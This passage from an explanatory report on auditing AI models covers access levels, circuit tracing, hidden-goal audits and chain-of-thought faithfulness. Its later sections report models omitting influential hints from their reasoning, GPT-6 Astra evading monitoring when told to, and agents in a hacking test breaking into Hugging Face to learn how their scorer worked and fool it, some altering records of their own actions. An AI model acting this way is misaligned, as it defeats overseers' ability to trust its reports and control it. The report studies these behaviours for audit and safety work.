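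The theorem also assumes random applicants, which would be difficult for a charity because people who have just been refused loans are more likely to hand over their letters than people who got them. An explanation can also pass the check by matching the model in its region and still mislead in another way. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that a provider that controls both the model and the explanation method can produce misleading explanations.

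### What more access adds

All of these limits apply to an auditor who has explanations without the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example for a lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| black-box | outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | change only the age of the account and compare the decisions |
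| grey-box | some internal information, such as certain activations | see whether an internal value changes when the decision doesn't |
| white-box | weights, activations and slopes, and the ability to train the model further | prove that a set of facts is a sufficient reason |
| outside-the-box | training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests | trace an odd rule to errors in the old loans |

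Black-box access alone solves much of the problem, because an auditor who can query the model can enter Ann's details instead of inferring her outcome from another applicant's letter. The auditor can also find differences that a comparison of outcomes would miss. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants who differ only in a protected trait and both get a loan, although the model penalises one more heavily for debt. An auditor could raise both applicants' debt step by step and see whether the model refuses one earlier than the other.

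Queries can prove that a failure exists, but Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can prove that a complex model has none unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Eight queries are enough for the lender's tree because it has only eight possible inputs. An auditor who has the weights can follow the slopes toward inputs that cause failures, or use a solver to prove a claim about a whole region of inputs. Casper and colleagues also suggest looking for information that a model doesn't hold. For example, if an auditor fears that a language model flatters its users' politics, neutral answers are weak evidence against it, and it is stronger evidence if no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. They acknowledge that methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

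An auditor can't tell from a model's weights where a rule came from, so white-box access can't replace access to the training data. In Rotterdam, for example, reporters saw from the training data how few young people the welfare model had learned from.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, mainly because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, whatever is inside it. That minimum is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the auditor queries the model the lender uses, which a published cryptographic commitment can help to establish.

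Companies object that wider access could let their models leak. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

### Should regulators accept post-hoc explanations?

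Günther and colleagues strongly doubt that current post-hoc methods for explaining single decisions could be appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses of AI, including under the EU's AI Act. They think a provider should at least also state in what sense its model is simple, or over what region the explanation is stable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model deserves trust, and that the only solution is a third-party auditor with more access to the model. Popoola and Sheppard go further and call post-hoc methods structurally incapable of certifying that a model reasons fairly.

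Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. For language models, he instead proposes specifying the permitted reasoning in advance as a network of probabilities that experts can inspect and revise. His objection applies to LIME but not to sufficient reasons, which are claims about the model itself, so an applicant can refute a false one with a single counterexample.

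Defenders of post-hoc methods can also say that a local explanation isn't meant to describe how the model treats other people. If the lender writes to an applicant that it would have accepted them with a two-year-old account, the applicant has learned what they wanted to know, even though the statement is uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition. Günther and colleagues answer that nobody can judge a method from isolated explanations, and that the methods examine the model's behaviour on other inputs. This is a good reason for a regulator to want more than the letter, but the letter can still be useful to the applicant.

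The best reason to keep these methods is that they suggest hypotheses an auditor can then test by running the model. A model with 300 features has about 45,000 pairs of features, so the auditor needs some way to choose what to test first. LIME provided a starting point for the newsgroup classifier by highlighting words from message headers. An auditor who tests the scores this way wastes a few queries when a score is wrong, but may find a fault they would not have thought to look for when it is correct.

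## Can researchers trace the pathway inside a language model?

An auditor who has a language model's weights can form hypotheses by examining the model's internals as well as its inputs. Deleting words from a prompt may show which ones mattered, but not how the model used them to reach its answer. Because single units are hard to label, researchers first translate the activations into something more readable and link the results into a proposed pathway. They then change parts of that pathway in the running model and check whether the output responds as predicted. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published the best-known attempt in two long papers in March 2025.

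### From activations to readable features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a feature in the sense of something the model may have learned to detect, such as a mention of Texas. In a simple version, the autoencoder computes the features a from the activations x, and then tries to rebuild x from a:

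a = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Training sets the weights to minimise this total over many texts:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of a)

The first term penalises poor rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

In the earlier example of superposition, two activations represented the facts A, B and C, and A and B together gave (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that uses the same pairs of numbers as its weights turns this into 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, which is much easier to read. But rebuilding the activations from those three values gives (0.25, 0.43), so half of the original is lost. Autoencoders for large models also lose part of the activations.

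A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model got from there to the next point. A transcoder has a similar form but imitates a whole layer of units, so it takes the layer's input and tries to reproduce its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

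rebuilt output of layer k = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

Here aⱼ holds the features at layer j, and Dⱼₖ holds the weights from those features to layer k. A single feature can then represent a concept that the model repeats through many layers, replacing a chain of near-copies. In one example, this shortened the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. They sometimes mislabel even arithmetic features. From sample texts, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". When they plotted its activation for every pair of numbers below 100, they found that it detects a number ending in 6 plus a number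 ending in 9. Researchers can't make such a complete plot for a feature that seems to mean "harmful request".

### Linking the features into a graph

The researchers next replace the model's ordinary layers of units with the transcoder, creating a replacement model that keeps the original's attention. To study one prompt, they add an error term at each layer, equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and fix the attention at its values from the original run. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. These adjustments guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

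With attention held fixed, the incoming sum of each feature is a plain total of contributions from earlier ones:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to that feature. A "say a capital" feature with an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4 contributes another 0.6. If an error term contributes −0.3, the total is 1.5.

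In an attribution graph, the nodes are the features, input tokens, error terms and most likely outputs, and the arrows are the contributions between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand. Anthropic has since released open-source tools for drawing these graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

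### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities. An auditor could not easily tell which by editing the prompt. If Oakland replaces Dallas, the right answer is "Sacramento", and the model could reach it either way.

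The attribution graph suggests these steps:

1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital.
3. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin".

The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use a memorised shortcut alongside the reasoning. To test the graph, the researchers changed groups of features in the original model. They suppressed a group by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values.

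| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| suppress "say a capital" | the model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | the model answers "Sacramento" |

The swap in the last row is the most convincing test because the prompt still mentions only Dallas. It shows that the model can use a represented state to choose a capital, but not how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer. Some of the other agreement with the graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interventions hold part of the model fixed, and effects on features in that part automatically match the graph's direct links. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

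A medical example is closer to an audit. Researchers described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances. According to the graph, the symptoms and, most strongly, the pregnancy activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders the model had also represented. A doctor could examine and dispute such an intermediate diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues warn, though, that one case does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

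### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a successful graph, and longer to test it.

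The failures occur partly because the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model, leaving out the error terms. Its most likely next token matched the original's for 50 per cent of prompts. The test excluded easy tokens, which the original predicts with at least 80 per cent confidence, so the match on ordinary text may be better. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

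The replacement model could produce the same outputs as the original through different mechanisms, so the researchers also tested the graphs with interventions. They switched off one feature at a time, measured the effect on later features, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between those effects and the influence the graphs predicted. When they made the same change in the original model and the error-corrected replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. An auditor can therefore trust links between nearby layers more than chains that span many layers.

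The error terms are nodes without labels or incoming arrows, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs, which an auditor may most want to understand, are more likely to cause this problem because the transcoder's training covers them poorly.

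The graph also leaves out part of how attention works. It includes the information that attention moved from one token to another, but not why attention selected the first token. For example, the researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question on when the Second World War ended, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified B as correct. If a language model read a loan file and wrote "refuse", a graph might likewise trace the answer to one line of the file without showing why the model selected that line.

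The graph also omits inactive features, although their inactivity may explain the output. When asked which sport Michael Batkin (an invented name) plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. "Can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. The graph for Batkin shows the "can't answer" features but not the inactive features that would have suppressed them. The researchers found those by comparing the prompt with one about the basketball player Michael Jordan. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random. This comparison resembles a contrastive explanation because, as with a loan decision, the auditor needs a second case to compare with the first.

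Because of these gaps, a graph with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues say their method would very likely miss computation that matters for safety, and that failing to find a problem should make an auditor only modestly more confident in the model's safety.

### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Suppose a method had none of these gaps. The circuit it found might still be one of many that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked into this with networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR in more than one way:

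- **Method 1** works out "x1 or x2" and "x1 and x2", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false.
- **Method 2** works out "x1 but not x2" and "x2 but not x1", and outputs 1 if either is true.

| x1, x2 | x1 or x2 | x1 and x2 | x1 but not x2 | x2 but not x1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

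The methods always give the same output but use different steps. Only Method 1 checks whether both inputs are 1. Researchers trace a network's circuit to find out which steps it uses.

Researchers can start from the network or from a candidate method. If they start from the network, they look for a part that gives the right outputs when it runs alone, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues found 85 such circuits in the XOR network. They could label each circuit's units as logical steps in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one very simple behaviour.

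A circuit that works alone may not be the one the network normally uses, so this test is fairly easy to pass. In the second approach, the researcher intervenes in the whole network. The researcher picks a candidate method, guesses which units hold the result of each step, and copies their activations from one run into another. For example, with the input (1, 1), both steps of Method 1 are true, so the output is 0. With the input (0, 1), the step "x1 and x2" is false. If the guess is right, copying that step's activations from the second run into the first should change the output to 1. A guess passes if the network's output matches every such prediction. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate methods on the XOR network. Both passed, with a combined total of 159 different assignments of steps to units.

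As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first approach, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the second. Choosing the smallest circuit did not resolve this ambiguity.

A language model might have fewer valid explanations than these small networks. A network with two yes-or-no inputs has only four cases to get right, so the tests constrain its explanation very little, whereas a language model has to perform a huge number of tasks with the same units. One of the experiments supports this somewhat. The number of explanations fell as the researchers trained a network on up to four logical tasks at once, with no clear further drop beyond four. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s also had many explanations,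 with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might be different and argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

A second reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but give identical predictions. This reply suits a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to tell an applicant why the model refused them, because the reason may differ between two circuits that pass the same tests.

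Researchers could also make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states, including a causal justification for every part it leaves out, or requiring several independent kinds of evidence. They acknowledge that a unique explanation may not be achievable.

Auditors can probably best answer the objection by making a narrower claim. They can say that a represented state affected the answer about Dallas without identifying a unique set of units, and the swap directly tests that claim. The objection also does not apply to a claim that holds in every circuit that passes the tests, although listing all of those circuits is possible only in very small networks.

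### Searching for planted behaviours

It is easier to measure how much these tools help an auditor when the right answer is known. Researchers therefore train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model was trained on invented documents about flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of the flaws and not to reveal its goal. It then began to exploit other flaws that it had seen only in the documents.

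Four teams who didn't know the goal investigated the model, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This shows that more access helped, but not how much studying the internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data for the invented documents.

Lindsey and colleagues later traced the same model when they already had a description of its hidden goal. They found a feature for the reward models' flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. When the model wrote poems, it tended to add an unrequested verse about the poem itself. In one example, suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. But when the model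 added chocolate to recipes, most of the influence came through other pathways, so even a correctly identified goal explained only part of the behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using one of two methods. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool or set of results. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

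| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| chat only | 35.5% |
| chat and transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| chat and many varied openings for the target's reply | 51.6% |
| chat and many varied raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| chat and a change to activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools required no access to the target's internals. A second model wrote many different prompts for the target, and the auditor read the results. Internal tools did help with some targets. Among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with an internal tool. The rate stayed at about 34 per cent for models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any kind of target.

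Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the auditor, which sometimes neglected the tool, mistook noise for signal, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, might use the same evidence better. None of the auditors could read the training data, so the study cannot show whether access to a model's internals is more useful than access to its training data.

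Auditors can also use internal access to alter a model's activations and see how its output changes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests for bias this way. The method often indicated substantial bias where ordinary comparisons of inputs and outputs appeared to show little, and a different way of altering the inputs then supported its findings. For an auditor who suspects a proxy, this result is more promising than the average scores in AuditBench because it concerns a specific suspicion, whereas AuditBench's auditor had to guess what was wrong.

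### Interpretability in audits before release

Developers have begun to use these methods on models before release, and they describe some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes a case where the methods served mainly to check how far ordinary safety tests could be trusted. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on treating the scenario as one. The researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during training and found some that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, an effect they could not have found by reading its answers alone.

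*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) describes a more recent method for finding concepts that a model could put into words but may not have written down. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in each activation would affect the model's later output and averages this effect over many contexts. For a given prompt, it then lists the words that the current activations make the model more likely to produce. According to the paper, the model uses the representations that the lens finds for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning, while much of its other processing is automatic and the model cannot report it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places these representations in a band of intermediate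 layers.

An auditor could use the lens to look for a concept like "Texas" without first training a transcoder with millions of features. Because the lens relies on averages, an activation that usually leads to the word "Texas" may do something else in the case under audit, so the auditor still has to test the link with an intervention. The lens also reveals little about the automatic processing, where a learned bias could operate without the model ever being poised to mention it.

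### Behaviours that nobody planted

Training a model to have an odd habit may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours that had arisen naturally. Their system samples 30 replies to each prompt, flags an unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which edits change how often that behaviour occurs.

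In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. The function "randomNum(max, min)" multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. The input names caused the error, which occurred in only 1 of 30 replies after the system changed them to "a" and "b".

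The researchers then asked whether internal tools could help someone predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also make up to five calls to one of these tools:

- a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature
- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
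- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary prose

None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools sometimes supplied useful facts, but in other cases they misled the predictor. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included such a claim only 0.6 per cent of the time.

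This is strong evidence that reading activations adds little to reading the conversation when an auditor wants to predict the effect of a prompt edit. It does not count against interventions, which the test excluded because they would come close to running the edit itself, or against attribution graphs, which the researchers did not test. An auditor who can query the model can run the edit instead of predicting its effect. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation costs one to two dollars, so it seems sensible to try prompt edits first and keep circuit tracing, which takes hours, for cases like Dallas and Austin, where an edit would give the same answer under both explanations.

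## Is a model's written reasoning a record of how it decided?

A conversation with a language model is easier for an auditor to read than the model's activations, and many newer models add much more text by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that handles loan files might write that the applicant has no missed payments and little debt, but that the account is two months old and the lender excludes new accounts, and then answer "refuse". This text resembles a log because it lists steps in order and is written at the time of the decision. But separate software writes a log, whereas the model produces its chain of thought token by token, in the same way as it produces the answer, and nothing in that process checks the text against the activations.

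Researchers still often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this practice, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### Working or afterthought

A model reads back each token it has written before it produces the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes:

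prompt → reasoning → answer

prompt → answer

The written reasoning is part of the computation if the facts in the loan file reach the answer through the text, as in a sum worked out on paper. If the model gets from the file to the answer directly, the answer doesn't depend on the written account, however sensible it sounds. One response can contain both kinds of reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can go on reasoning long after they have reached an answer.

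### Planting a hint

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to add something to the input that changes its answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model accepts an applicant, but refuses the same applicant after the tester adds a note to the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the reasoning mentions only the age of the account, it has left out what changed the decision.

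Anthropic used this test in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the design and results. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, including a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and an answer presented as improperly obtained. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint. When training led models to exploit such hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

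Young ran a similar test on 12 models with openly published weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an auditor who receives only the answer misses most of them. The rates also depend on the classification method, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

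METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticises Anthropic's version of the test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). One objection is that a model may reach the hinted option by guessing. A model that picks at random among four options on each run will switch to the hinted one in 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19 per cent, of cases without any influence from the hint. The hints were also so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. Finally, METR considers the standard too strict, because the test counts the whole text as unfaithful if a model works through every step of a clue but writes that the clue came from a dream.

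*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary questions, without planted hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. It might answer "yes" both when asked whether account A is older than account B and when asked whether B is older than A. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

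### Editing the reasoning

A tester can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer follows. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) was an early study of this kind, and Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use a more controlled version. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google:

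| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Answers that became wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| general knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The answer depended more on the written steps when the task was harder for the model. On school mathematics, the model usually continued as if an error in the steps weren't there, so an auditor who found one could not assume that it had affected the answer.

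An unchanged answer can mean that the model ignored the text, or that it read the text and corrected the error. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these cases apart, but the share it counted as ignoring the error varied from 4 to 89 per cent depending on how its instructions were worded. The share of wrong answers didn't depend on that wording. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to the difficulty of the task, but the type of edit also mattered in multi-step arithmetic, where the answer became wrong after 64.5 per cent of changes to numbers and no more than about 24 per cent of changes to the wording.

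Results for one model do little to predict results for another. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of commercial models. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this changed the answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. With xAI's Grok-4, it changed the answer 1.4 per cent of the time when the task was to judge the sentiment of a text.

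These tests can make a model's reasoning look unfaithful just because the model is good at the task: if it gets the right answer with or without its reasoning, the answer never changes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* is named after this problem. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a broader objection, that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally. Jia and Mu accept this limit, claiming only to show how far the text constrains the answer. They leave the question of whether the text matches the internal computation to methods such as attribution graphs. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that a model may use unwritten steps even when it needs its written reasoning.

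Developers can train models to do better on these tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that an improvement on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another.

### When a model has to write things down

The results on hard questions support an argument for trusting written reasoning more when the model needs it to do the task. An ordinary language model puts each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of consecutive steps before producing a token. The tokens it writes are the only results it can send back to the first layer. If a task needs a longer sequence of steps, some of the work has to pass through the text, where an auditor may see it.

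METR tested this by giving models clues to mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles, one of which gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also tested each model on each clue without letting it write anything, and classed the clue as needing written reasoning if the model then gave the right answer a probability of 1 per cent or less.

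METR found only three runs, out of 21,272 with clues of that kind, in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. The models were much less reliable at reporting that they had used a clue, even a complex one. An auditor can therefore trust the steps of a long calculation more than what the model wrote, or left out, about where its starting point came from.

METR then gave another model the problem and the reasoning, without the clue, and asked whether the answer had come from a clue. The second model correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used one and 96.2 per cent of those that had not. Even at that accuracy, many flags would be false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 decisions relied on a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of them along with about 376 that did not, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

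METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and it tested models from 2025. The argument is also weaker in the cases that worry a lender's auditor, because a model can react to a name or a postcode without writing any steps. Reasoning that doesn't mention ethnicity is therefore weak evidence that ethnicity or a proxy for it played no part. Changing the name and running the model again is a better test.

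### GPT-6 Astra

Even where a model needs its reasoning, the text is useful only if people can use it to learn what the model is doing. Researchers call this quality monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The model's system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

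OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument from necessity, but some harmful actions also need little reasoning.

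OpenAI says it is still investigating and that keeping reasoning monitorable remains a core goal of its research. It also says the results show that auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought are important. It monitors full records of Astra's work inside the company, including the reasoning, and has extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

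A change in how models are built could weaken the argument from necessity. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers several times (Fortune, 2026). Such a model can do more computation before it has to write anything. The safety experts Fortune quoted were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

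### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators have already used chains of thought as evidence after a serious incident. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI's offices. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them left each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

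The investigators' main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although many transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity.

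To find out why the agents had attacked, the investigators used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Interest expressed in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| the program that would score the test, or information about it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
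| helping other agents | 21 |

The scoring program was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30, though the two were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and hoped to fool the scorer. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers. The messages support this, because the agents had spent days organising projects to trick the scorer.

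The reasoning also contained evidence of what the agents knew, which a list of their actions could not have provided. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they or other agents were doing something unintended.

METR is less confident in its account of this incident than in those of simpler ones. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and they didn't have time to check the labels for motives carefully. Sol made errors that they missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were also copies of Sol, and METR cannot rule out that Sol misled the investigators. OpenAI could remove non-public information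 from the report, and limited direct quotations from the reasoning to 30 passages. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

In at least 96 transcripts, agents altered the recorded results of their own actions, apparently as small tests. They showed no similar tendency to alter their reasoning, and some described the alterations in it. For the altered steps, the chain of thought was better evidence of what had happened than the record of actions.

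The labels are based on the motives that agents wrote down, and an agent might have joined the attack even without the motive it mentioned. To test that, the investigators would have had to rerun the agents under different conditions, such as with a task they could complete. They could not rerun the model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

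## When is an explanation meaningful to the person who uses it?

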